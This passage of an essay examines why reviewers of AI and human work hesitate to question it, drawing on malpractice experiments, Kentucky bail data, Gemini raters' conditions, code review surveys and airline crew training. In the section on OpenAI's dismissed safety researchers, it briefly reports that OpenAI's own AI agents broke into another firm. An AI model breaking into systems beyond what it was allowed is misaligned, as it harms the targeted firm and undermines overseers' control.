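The experiments support only part of this. In every version the radiologist missed a real abnormality, either by rejecting the AI's correct alarm or by agreeing with its mistaken all-clear. The experiments therefore don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false alarm, leading to a harmful operation. If jurors judged that as severely as rejecting a correct alarm, radiologists would have no legal reason to prefer the AI's opinion to their own.

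*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an older experiment, includes doctors who follow bad advice. In it, 2,000 American adults read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The dose the doctor chose always harmed the patient, so accepting the advice meant following a bad recommendation and rejecting it meant ignoring a good one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

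In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American and German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries hear experts from each side and decide for themselves.

| Average rating (higher means more reasonable) | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
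|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Doctor accepts unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Doctor rejects unusual dose, gives standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Doctor rejects standard dose, gives unusual one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice and gave five times the usual dose. Either choice could have lowered the rating, so the AI's part is clearer in a comparison of doctors who gave the same dose. Among Americans, agreement with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 points in 2023, whichever dose the doctor gave.

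Tacconelli and colleagues treat the later American result as a successful replication. The pattern is the same, but agreeing with the AI gave only about a third as much protection as in the earlier result. Americans may have become more used to AI making mistakes, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. In Germany, physicians gave clear credit for agreeing with the AI only when the dose was unusual, and the public did so only when it was standard.

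In these experiments, a doctor gained little or nothing by rejecting an AI's unusual advice, even though that meant giving the standard dose. Legal scholars, however, had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following such advice because the law favors standard care.

Most doctors will never read these ratings, and Tacconelli and colleagues expect the law to influence doctors mainly through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. The ratings also concern only what happens after a patient is harmed. As Tobia and colleagues note, a doctor who is confident that the AI's advice will injure the patient should reject it whatever a jury might think, because preventing the injury also prevents the lawsuit.

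These experiments tested overrides, in which a doctor rejects the AI's advice, but not questions or escalations. A doctor who asked a colleague before deciding would probably look careful to a jury, as the radiologist who read the scan twice did. A written question might be riskier, because if she asks about a danger, accepts a weak answer and goes ahead, the patient's lawyer can use the question to show that she knew about the danger. Fear of liability therefore gives doctors a clearer reason to avoid overriding an AI than to avoid asking about its advice, though it may discourage them from asking in writing.

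### When a recommendation takes the blame

The best evidence that people use recommendations to protect themselves from blame comes from Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky. Court officers there phone a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. By early 2011, the officer could tell the judge whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. That June, legislators added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money.

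The algorithm didn't change, and the recommendation followed directly from a risk level judges could already hear. If judges used the algorithm only for information, the recommendation should have made no difference.

Albright examined about 131,000 bail decisions and found that judges' lenient decisions rose by 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Part of this rise occurred because the new law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After accounting for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% rise to the recommendation itself for defendants near the border between moderate and high risk. Judges even became more lenient toward people on minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk must have been obvious without an algorithm.

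The proposed reason is that only one kind of mistake is visible. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error. If she keeps someone in jail who would have behaved well, nobody ever finds out. In slightly simplified notation, the judge in Albright's model requires money when

p × B > q × J

Here p is the chance that the defendant will commit a crime or miss court if released without paying, and B is the blame the judge would then face. q is the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, and J is the burden on the judge of jailing someone.

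Suppose B is 10, J is 2 and half of defendants can't pay. The judge then requires money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame to 5, she requires it only above 20%. She now releases people with a 15% risk without requiring money, although she thinks they are as dangerous as before. Albright makes the same point in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), saying that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

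Effort can't explain much of the change, since a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". But judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought legislators had the right to set bail policy. Albright inferred the role of blame from the decisions rather than measuring it, and respect for the legislature would produce much the same numbers.

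A risk assessment can also expose officials to blame when they depart from it. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail went on to kill, partly because the bail decision did not fit the risk assessment. This is consistent with Angelova and colleagues' finding that judges follow advice to detain more often just before an election.

A company's approval process can, by inference, protect a reviewer as the legislature protected Kentucky's judges. If the rules allow a change to go live once the tests pass and one person has approved it, the programmer can point to the rules when something goes wrong. If she holds up the change for a day and the function is sound, she alone is responsible for the delay. Her manager also sees a late release immediately but may not see a double charge for months.

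### Raters who may no longer skip

Google uses contractors, many of them hired through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, to check the answers of its AI model Gemini. Until December 2024, raters could skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, for example in coding or math. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that TechCrunch saw internal guidance that month in which Google told GlobalLogic to stop letting raters skip these prompts.

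Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could now skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful, according to Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, a repost of Engadget's updated report. In response, Google told Engadget that its raters do a wide range of tasks across many products and provide valuable feedback.

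Raters can still express doubt in the note, so the rule did not silence them, but it took away the easiest way to avoid giving a judgment they could not support. The note is useful only if someone reads it and passes the answer to a person who knows the subject. Otherwise, a rater who understands the language of an answer about drug doses, but not the medicine, may score it well for being clear.

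Google told the Guardian in 2025 that ratings are one of many measures it combines to assess how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". This defense has some merit, because a layperson can judge whether an answer is readable, and one person's errors matter less in a large average. But averaging doesn't remove errors that most laypeople share, and a plausible wrong answer about chemotherapy would probably fool many of them in the same way.

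Time limits made it harder for raters to pursue doubts. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, reposts a September 2025 Guardian investigation for which Varsha Bansal interviewed Casilli and 10 current and former GlobalLogic workers. One rater said her limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. If she spent 10 minutes checking a doubtful claim, she had five left for the rest of the task.

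Managers first told another worker, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, that quality mattered more than quantity, but soon they were asking why she had spent an hour on a task. After two months, she said, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done" and not to worry about what she was putting out. One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she had no expertise in. A colleague reported having to check answers on astrophysics and math despite having "no knowledge" of either.

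Bansal also reports that GlobalLogic had several people rate the same answers, and that those whose ratings differed met to agree on one. According to one worker, the more domineering person bullied the other into changing the rating. A rater who suspected a problem that others had missed could therefore expect to lose a quarter of an hour and face an argument, but she could avoid both by giving the rating she thought the others would give.

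Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for those with specialist skills. Repeated layoffs in 2025 reduced the workforce to roughly 1,500. Raters who think they may be laid off next have good reason to keep their output up.

Ten people who agreed to talk to a reporter are not a fair sample of these workers, but similar complaints date back to Bard, Gemini's predecessor. OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quotes a Bloomberg report from that time, which described deadlines as short as three minutes. In May 2023 a worker at another Google contractor wrote to the US Congress that the pace would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

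*Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) reports on four people who started contracts with the two companies between December 2025 and May 2026. They earned more per hour than in previous similar jobs, but described long hours, erratic schedules and dismissals they could not understand. Two of the four had recently lost the work. Better pay gives a worker more to lose, and if she can't tell why a colleague was dismissed, she can't rule out that it was for asking too many questions.

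The other explanations fit the raters in the Guardian's report poorly. The raters knew what they did not understand and said so, at least to a reporter, but the rules required them to rate the answers anyway.

### Punishment for speaking up

A reviewer may also fear punishment for challenging an output. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that 82% of AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Their reasons included fear of being blacklisted in the industry (42%) and fear of losing shares in the company (40%).

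The marketing firm Movchan Agency ran the survey. Readers can't treat its 82% figure as a rate for the industry without knowing how many people answered and how the agency found them. The question was also very broad, covering concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. Someone who had raised 50 doubts over the years but kept one about a sales claim to themselves would count as silent.

The reasons respondents gave are more interesting than the total, because blacklisting and lost shares are penalties for causing trouble rather than for seeming slow. But if the agency offered respondents a list of reasons, the list may have determined which ones ranked highest. Workers might also find it easier to admit in a survey that they feared losing their shares than that they feared looking stupid.

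In a small field study at a global consulting firm, *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme et al., 2026), employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same subjects aloud with an AI interviewer. In 20–41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favorable rating, an employee gave a favorable rating and later voiced a substantial concern. Even then, employees softened and limited their criticism and avoided questions of responsibility. How much they protected themselves varied with how legitimate they thought the exercise was.

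Some of these employees may have meant both things, since a person can be satisfied overall and still have a serious complaint. But if reviewers speak as these consultants did, a company should look at how they phrase their comments as well as how many they write. When a programmer approves code but comments "might be worth a look at some point", that could be the closest they are willing to come to saying that customers may pay twice.

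In October 2026, staff at the AI company OpenAI saw three colleagues dismissed in a prominent case, and the company and the researchers disagree about what happened. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

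The researchers reject this. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in at another firm by OpenAI's own AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

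The three researchers also wrote in the letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". This is their impression, and nobody has published a count of concerns raised before and after the firings. The three were not routine reviewers of AI output, and their dispute is about what they shared with outsiders.

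The case still shows how a dismissal could affect people who had no part in it. OpenAI may be entirely right about the facts, but it did not publicly specify what the three had shared. A colleague who doesn't know what was forbidden may be overly cautious and keep quiet about some concerns that the company wanted to hear. Reassuring her that speaking up won't make her look incompetent would not change her mind.

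### Where costs explain more than embarrassment, and where they fail

Rules, pay and liability explain sudden changes in behavior better than embarrassment does. Kentucky's judges were presumably as worried about looking incompetent in July 2011 as in May, but they decided differently because the recommendation had changed. These incentives also explain why people with secure reputations keep quiet. A radiologist with 30 years' experience can ask a colleague anything without embarrassment, but she is as liable as a newcomer if she overrules the AI and is wrong.

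Incentives also explain silence when nobody is watching. In a study by Beck and colleagues, people checking emissions tables flagged fewer figures when they had to type in the correct ones.

But people also keep quiet where asking has almost no downside. In the Indian villages, no rule or law penalized a visit to the adviser, yet visits fell by more than half when going suggested a low test score. Almog's participants lowered their chance of a bonus to impress a stranger who had no power over their pay.

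Nor do costs explain why people accept wrong answers when they would gain by rejecting them, as Shaw and Nave's paid participants often did.

People may also stay silent to avoid penalties that don't exist. A programmer who has heard about one unexplained dismissal may think it is dangerous to ask questions, even if her company would welcome them. Her silence is reasonable given what she believes, but the company has no rule to change, so it would have to correct her belief.

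A firm that employs raters could test how much the timer discourages questions by stopping it whenever a rater asks one. The same people would still see each question, so asking would be just as embarrassing. If raters then asked many more questions, the timer had been discouraging them.

If raters asked no more questions after the timer was stopped, the timer might still be part of the reason they stay silent. Suppose a rater gains 3 points from an answer, but loses 4 in time and 4 in embarrassment by asking. Stopping the timer removes only the first loss, and letting her ask in private removes only the second. Either way she would still lose 4 points to gain 3, so she stays silent. She asks only if the firm does both, so a firm that tried one remedy at a time would wrongly conclude that neither worked.

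## Whether the fear of asking persists when a machine did the work

An AI seems to offer both remedies, since asking it a question takes seconds and no colleague has to see it. If the programmer doesn't understand the resending function, she can ask the agent that wrote it what stops a customer from paying twice. The agent won't think less of her or have a say in her promotion, and she can ask again in simpler terms as often as she likes.

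The classroom findings may not carry over to AI review, because Butler's pupils, like the villagers in Karnataka, were trying to hide a lack of ability from other people.

The opposing view is that reviewers still fear looking ignorant, but in front of different people. A colleague submitted the agent's change, a manager chose the agent, and other reviewers seem to understand its code. The programmer reviewing the change can question the agent without any of them knowing, but if its answer doesn't satisfy her, she still has to ask a person.

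### Asking a machine and asking a person

People often say that it is easier to ask a machine for help than a person. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) is an interview study of people who turned to AI for help with interpersonal problems. One participant said that asking people made him feel embarrassed, "like I owe them a favor", but asking an AI did not. Another liked that an AI never became impatient when he asked too many questions.

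In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), some participants who were stuck on a task waited more than three minutes before asking a person for help, although they were visibly stressed, and some asked too late to finish. Several said they would ask a robot sooner because it would not judge them. The study recorded the delays, but participants only predicted that they would ask a robot sooner.

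Three experiments by So, Sussman and Yang, described by MIT Sloan, compared human and AI advisers more directly. When the two were supposedly about equally competent, most people preferred the human and would pay more for one. The preference reversed when people would have to reveal something embarrassing.

These were clients choosing an adviser, but if reviewers choose the same way, the fear of asking could persist even while they keep asking questions. A programmer who is comfortable with a gap in her knowledge would ask the colleague who knows payments, while one who is ashamed of it would ask the agent. The ashamed programmer's manager would see that she asks plenty of questions, but not that she avoids the person most likely to have the right answer.

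*Exploring online help seeking tendencies*, which included an observational study of real users, found that people with practical problems preferred human agents to service robots. Checking payment code is also a practical problem, but a customer who contacts a company's help desk has little reputation to protect there. The result is therefore better evidence of which helper people think is useful than of which one embarrasses them.

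### Embarrassment without an audience

Asking for help can threaten people's own sense of competence, so some of the fear could persist when nobody else is present. It may also take very little to make a machine feel like a person. Association for Psychological Science's *Will I Look Dumb?* describes an experiment in which people received hints on hard problems from a computer icon. The icon had a face and a speech bubble for some participants and looked like an ordinary computer for others. People who believed that intelligence is fixed felt more embarrassed about getting help from the icon with a face, while those who believed that it can grow did not.

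Today's AI agents have names and hold fluent conversations, so they might seem more human than a drawing of a face. But many reviewers talk to them all day and may have stopped feeling watched. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

Some people resent a machine's judgment of their work. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, tried an AI tool that suggested improvements to reviewers' comments on submitted papers where the comments were vague, possibly mistaken or impolite. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the suggestions, and reviewers could ignore them. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of these reviewers and interviewed nine for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*

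"I don't like this AI. It's like a critic," one reviewer said. He had finished his review and did not want to hear that he had explained something badly. He expected senior reviewers to be even less receptive. In the survey, more experienced reviewers were less likely to revise their reviews, but the correlation was modest (−0.30) and their reviews may have needed less work.

This is weak evidence that people would be afraid to question an AI. Most complaints were that the suggestions were generic, which is a reason to ignore advice rather than feel hurt by it. The average usefulness rating was 4.2 out of 7, close to neutral, and 29 of the 51 reviewers revised their reviews. They also had not asked for feedback, whereas a programmer who questions an agent decides what to ask and when to stop. Her pride is more likely to suffer if the agent comments on her review than if she asks it to explain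 its code.

### Where colleagues' questions have gone

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Staff now took questions to Claude first that they had once asked colleagues. One employee reported asking far more questions than before, but said that "80-90% of them go to Claude".

Those two changes have opposite effects on how many questions colleagues receive. Suppose an engineer used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 30 in all. If 80–90% go to Claude, her colleagues receive three to six, fewer than before even though she asks three times as many.

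The rise in questions suggests that something had been holding people back, though not necessarily fear of looking incompetent. One employee was glad not to "feel bad about taking my colleague's time", which sounds more like courtesy. A senior engineer found it sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, but said they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees saw no change in how their teams worked together.

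Anthropic has an interest in the finding that Claude answers questions well, and staff knew their responses were not anonymous. People with strong opinions about Claude may also have been more likely to take part. Much better models have been released since the study, so the share of questions that go to Claude could well be higher now.

Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), by Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for the company's coding agent, describes the same habit as a team norm under the heading "ask Claude, not the author". Engineers used to start by finding the person who wrote the code. Fung explains that this no longer helps much, because Claude assists with every change. She advises engineers to work out what they need to know, ask Claude, and consider whether it can answer directly.

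The norm makes sense if the nominal author knows little more about the code than the reviewer does. It also spares a shy reviewer from approaching the author. But someone who goes straight to a colleague now has to depart from the team's usual practice as well as admit that she doesn't understand, which could make that conversation harder to start. Fung keeps human experts for security-sensitive code, legal risk and product judgment. The payment function would probably qualify, but it would reach an expert only if somebody recognized that it needed one.

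Reviewers elsewhere also ask AI about code changes. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. Of those who described how they used AI in review, 79% had used it to understand a change or guide their reading.

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using AI makes people less inclined to ask colleagues for feedback. In the study, 248 American office workers imagined preparing a presentation due the same day, with or without AI. After each scenario, they rated how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. Their average rating was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale when they imagined using AI.

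The fall was 0.41 points when people were thinking of ideas and 0.26 when they wanted feedback on a piece of work, the task closest to review. It was smaller, and could have been due to chance, when they wanted information or reassurance. Participants' comments suggested that they simply needed colleagues less. In the scenarios with AI, people who scored high on social anxiety were no less inclined to ask than the others, which gives little support to the fear explanation.

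These are small changes in what people said they would do. Chow and colleagues recruited only workers who used AI regularly and did not distrust it, and had everyone rate a no-AI scenario first. Participants also imagined using AI for their own work, whereas the programmer has to judge work an agent has already done.

### When the explanation comes from the system under review

An easy question to an agent helps little if the answer is wrong. An agent that misunderstood how the bank handles repeated payments will probably repeat that mistake when it explains its code.

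Five experiments show that an available answer can strongly suppress doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that the AI would almost always get wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

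In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

Removing the choice to consult the AI did not make much difference. When its answer appeared on the screen automatically, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without it. When they won or lost 10 cents for each answer they gave, they declined 7% with the AI and 39% without it. The money made them slightly more cautious, but most of the effect remained.

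Declining to answer a film question is different from asking for help, but a reviewer who never thinks "I don't know" has no reason to ask. An agent's summary of a change resembles the answers that appeared automatically in the experiments, because she reads it before she has formed any doubts. She should be less vulnerable, though, because a good coding agent is right far more often than the AI used there, and she can check its claims against the code.

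A less reliable helper can be more useful if people are much more willing to ask it. Suppose a reviewer has doubts about 100 changes, 20 of which are flawed. Embarrassment limits her to asking a colleague about 25 of them, chosen roughly at random. About five of those are flawed, and he spots four. If she asked the agent about all 100 instead, it would need to reveal at least five of the 20 flaws to do better than the colleague.

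This comparison leaves out what happens after a reassuring answer. If the agent revealed six flaws, the reviewer would approve the other 14 flawed changes with more confidence, and she would no longer mention any of them to her colleague. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of respondents said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Developers named useful ways to deal with most problems of AI review tools, but not this one.

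What the programmer asks also matters, because "Is this safe?" invites only reassurance, while "Which line stops the second charge?" gives her something to look up. If she then can't tell whether the line does what the agent says, the agent's answers can't help her further and she needs someone who knows payments.

### The people who can still see the question

The colleague who submitted the agent's code may be unable to answer questions about it. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 24% of developers said that authors couldn't explain or justify a change at least half the time. Among those who compared this with the time before AI-assisted coding, 49% said it happened more often and 26% said less often. One interviewee said that some authors, when asked why they hadn't done something differently, replied, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

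A question about machine-written code can expose both the reviewer who asks it and the author who submitted the code. If she asks in the public thread what prevents a customer from being charged twice and he can't say, everyone learns that he submitted code he doesn't understand. She may stay silent to spare him, a different motive from protecting herself. She may also find it easier to ask, because his ignorance makes hers look normal.

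The survey gives some support to the more hopeful possibility. In it, 31% of respondents agreed that authors took comments about their code less personally than before, 12% disagreed, and the rest did neither. Interviewees thought that authors felt less ownership of code an AI had written. A reviewer who used AI could also blame it for the criticism. One developer said, "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me".

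That excuse might let a reviewer ask a basic question without putting her name to it, but she is still responsible for what her AI posts. In the same survey, 19% said authors expressed frustration with AI-generated comments at least half the time. One developer said he was embarrassed when an agent acting on his behalf left many comments of doubtful value on someone's change.

Managers are a different audience because they lose time when a reviewer asks a question. Forty-one percent of respondents felt pressured at least half the time to review faster, and one interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". By inference, a manager who chose the agent for its speed might hear a question about its code as a complaint about his choice. A reviewer who worries about this fears looking slow or obstructive rather than ignorant, and knowing that the agent never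 judges anyone would not ease that fear.

AI may also change what a question reveals to other reviewers. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (2026) covers a Use.ai survey of 10,417 working adults in North America, Europe, Australia and Latin America. Of these, 56% said AI made it feel riskier to admit not knowing something at work, 49% said managers and colleagues expected them to have asked AI before asking a person, and 37% admitted to pretending to know something in the previous six months.

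Use.ai sells AI tools, which are easier to sell to people who are afraid to ask their colleagues for help. The figures also measure workers' perceptions, not the effects of AI. Without a similar survey from before AI, nobody can tell how many workers would have pretended anyway. Among workers aged 18 to 29, 71% said that admitting uncertainty had become riskier, compared with 44% of those aged 45 and over. This gap is consistent with signaling concerns, since colleagues are still forming opinions of younger workers, but younger workers may also use AI more or admit worries more readily.

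Students, too, can apparently look bad whether they ask a classmate or a machine for help. In *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), 13 of 17 students said that AI now often came between them and the classmates they asked for help. Someone who admitted to struggling might be told, "Oh, just ChatGPT that instead." One student recalled a seminar where people avoided AI, although the rules allowed it, because they feared being judged or accused of cheating.

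In a workplace where everyone is expected to ask AI first, a reviewer who still asks a question may look worse than before, because her coworkers may think she failed to understand something even with an AI's help. They may instead think better of her because they assume that a question the AI couldn't resolve must be hard. In experiments by Brooks and colleagues, people who sought advice on difficult tasks also looked better. Her coworkers' conclusion probably depends on whether they can see that she tried.

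Chow and colleagues found some support for this. In their scenarios, people were more inclined to ask a colleague after using AI in a workspace that colleagues could see than after using it privately. The difference was 0.31 points, larger than the effect of using AI at all. One participant said a visible conversation meant "I've proved to have tried already." Others liked that the colleague would already know the background.

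In a shared workspace, colleagues can already see when someone is stuck, just as the villagers' need was already obvious, so asking for help doesn't reveal it. However, Chow and colleagues placed people in the shared workspace, so their study doesn't show whether people would choose to work there. Almog's annotators relied less on AI when an evaluator could see how much they used it. Similarly, a programmer who finds it easy to ask an agent basic questions in private may ask fewer if her team can read everything she types to it.

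Asking an AI in private could instead prepare the programmer to talk to a person. The University of Amsterdam's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* suggests that new employees can gain confidence by asking AI first and then consulting colleagues. The agent can explain to her what a payment identifier is, and she can then ask the payments team whether their bank checks it. That helps only if she does ask the team, and she will be tempted to stop once the agent's explanation makes sense.

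### An experiment that would separate the two views

No published study appears to have measured help-seeking goals or threat to competence in people who review AI work. Two studies have measured parts of this, but neither put people in charge of approving an AI's output. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) includes a questionnaire on whether students worry about being judged, avoid asking a tutor when unsure, and use AI instead. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) measured how threatened people felt when they imagined receiving help from ChatGPT or a colleague, either on request or unasked.

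An experiment could extend the test that combines planted errors, public or private questions, and private reports of confusion afterwards. Researchers would recruit programmers from working teams and measure their goals and sense of threat some weeks beforehand, using statements like Karabenick's. They would then tell half the programmers that a colleague wrote the code and the other half that an AI wrote it and the colleague submitted it. To keep the description honest, they could use code that the colleague and an AI had written together.

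In each half, some reviewers could ask questions only in a thread that the colleague and a manager would read. Others could ask only an AI, in private, and would wait just as long for answers.

| Questions from reviewers who feel most threatened by asking, compared with others who are equally confused | If the fear disappears when an AI did the work | If the audience has only moved |
|---|---|---|
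| Team thread, colleague's code | Fewer | Fewer |
| Team thread, AI's code | About as many | Fewer |
| Private questions to an AI | About as many | About as many |

The second row would show whether the fear persists. If threatened reviewers asked questions freely in the thread about AI-written code, the stigma would have gone because a machine wrote the code. If they kept quiet there but questioned the AI in private, they would still be afraid of the same people. If they also asked the AI fewer questions in private, that would suggest they were embarrassed even without an audience, as with the icon that had a face.

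The study would have to be large. Suppose visibility cut the share of reviewers who asked a question from 30% to 20% for a colleague's code and made no difference for an AI's. If each person reviewed one change, researchers would need roughly 600 people in each of the four groups, or 2,400 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those two effects. Having each person review several changes would reduce the number of people needed.

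The experiment should also include wrong answers from the AI and let reviewers ask a person after they ask the AI. Researchers could then count how many well-founded doubts reviewers dropped after the AI reassured them. A company that tells its staff to ask the AI first needs to know how often this happens.

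## Whether training people to speak up works in cockpits and operating theatres

When an agent's explanation doesn't settle a doubt, the reviewer has to take the doubt to a person, often a senior one. Airlines have trained copilots to raise doubts with senior colleagues since the early 1980s, and hospitals have borrowed much of the training for doctors and nurses. Managers who want more questions could conclude from this history that they should improve the team's climate until people are no longer afraid to speak, or that they should set fixed procedures that require people to speak even if they are afraid.

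The evidence suggests that neither is enough alone. It comes from pilots, medical staff, and office and factory teams, so we can only infer how it applies to people who review AI work.

### Errors that copilots left unchallenged

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 that investigators had found the crew's actions caused or contributed to. The crews made 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70, investigators had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

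In one case, the captain did not relate the remaining fuel to the time and distance to the airport. The first officer (the copilot) was concerned about the fuel but did not say so in time. He had noticed the problem, but the NTSB generally could not tell whether a crew member had missed an error or had seen it and kept quiet, so the count of 70 includes both failures to notice and silence out of fear.

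Malpractice claims provide some evidence that surgical staff notice problems and don't speak up. *Operating Room Team Training Collaborative*, published by the malpractice insurer CRICO, reports that staff who examine surgical claims quite often learn that a co-worker had a concern and did not raise it. But people may remember a vague unease as a definite concern once they know something went wrong.

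Some kinds of error went unchallenged far more often than others.

| Type of error | Errors made | Errors that NTSB recorded as unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decisions, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedures, such as running a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |

The shares are rough, because when a crew member failed to challenge several similar errors at once, the NTSB linked the failure to only one of them. Even so, the difference between decisions and procedures is large. The NTSB suggests that a copilot can easily point out a forgotten switch, because nobody can argue with the correction. Telling the captain to abandon a landing questions the captain's judgment, and he may take it as a challenge to his authority.

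Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decisions were failures to act. These are hard to challenge because there is no obvious moment to speak up, and the copilot can keep hoping that the captain is about to act.

A programmer may face the same difficulty. She can report a misspelled name without offending anyone, but it is harder to say that the agent should not be resending payments at all. Because the safeguard is missing, there is also no faulty line for her to comment on.

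The captain and first officer were on their first day of flying together in 11 of the 15 cases where this was known, and more than half of the first officers were in their first year in the job. This fits the idea that people hold back most when a colleague has not yet formed an opinion of them. But pilots who are new to each other may also coordinate badly for other reasons, and new first officers may miss more errors.

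The figures also don't show how often copilots stay silent, because the NTSB studied only flights that went wrong. A copilot who spoke up and prevented a crash would not appear in its data.

### Rehearsed ways to disagree

Airlines responded with crew resource management, or CRM, which teaches crews to use everyone's knowledge instead of relying on the captain alone. In 1993, the US aviation regulator recommended that pilots learn the ideas in a classroom, practice them regularly in a simulator with video feedback, and have instructors and managers reinforce them in daily work. It warned that without refresher training, improved attitudes tended to return to their earlier level.

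Part of the training teaches junior crew members words for disagreeing, arranged in steps so they can start gently and become firmer. In one version, PACE, the steps are probe, alert, challenge and emergency.

| Step | A copilot during a landing | A programmer reviewing the payment change |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "What speed should we have here?" | "What stops this function from charging a customer twice?" |
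| Alert | "We're 20 knots too fast." | "I can't find anything that checks for a repeated payment." |
| Challenge | "We should go around and try again." | "We shouldn't release this until the payments team has looked at it." |
| Emergency | "Go around now." | She refuses to approve the change and tells the person in charge of the release. |

A polite question is the easiest step to take, but a busy captain can answer it without realizing that the copilot is worried. The later steps make the worry explicit, and the copilot doesn't have to think of a tactful sentence as the plane nears the ground.

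The NTSB proposed that the pilot flying the simulator should sometimes make an error on purpose, so that the other pilot could practice catching it and speaking up. This might teach bad habits, but the NTSB thought the practice was worth the risk.

### What evaluations of the training could measure

Evaluators can ask trainees whether they liked crew resource management (CRM) training, test what they learned, watch how they behave or count accidents. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. Trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behavior in the desired direction. But Salas and colleagues concluded that more and better evaluations were needed to truly determine its impact.

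*Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) covers 28 further accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees still liked the training, but the results for learning and behavior were mixed, and the review could not establish whether CRM had improved safety. O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, statistically combined 16 evaluations and found more positive results. Trainees' reactions averaged 4 out of 5, and the training had large effects on their attitudes and behavior. However, a pilot who challenges an instructor in a simulator may still not challenge a captain on a real flight.

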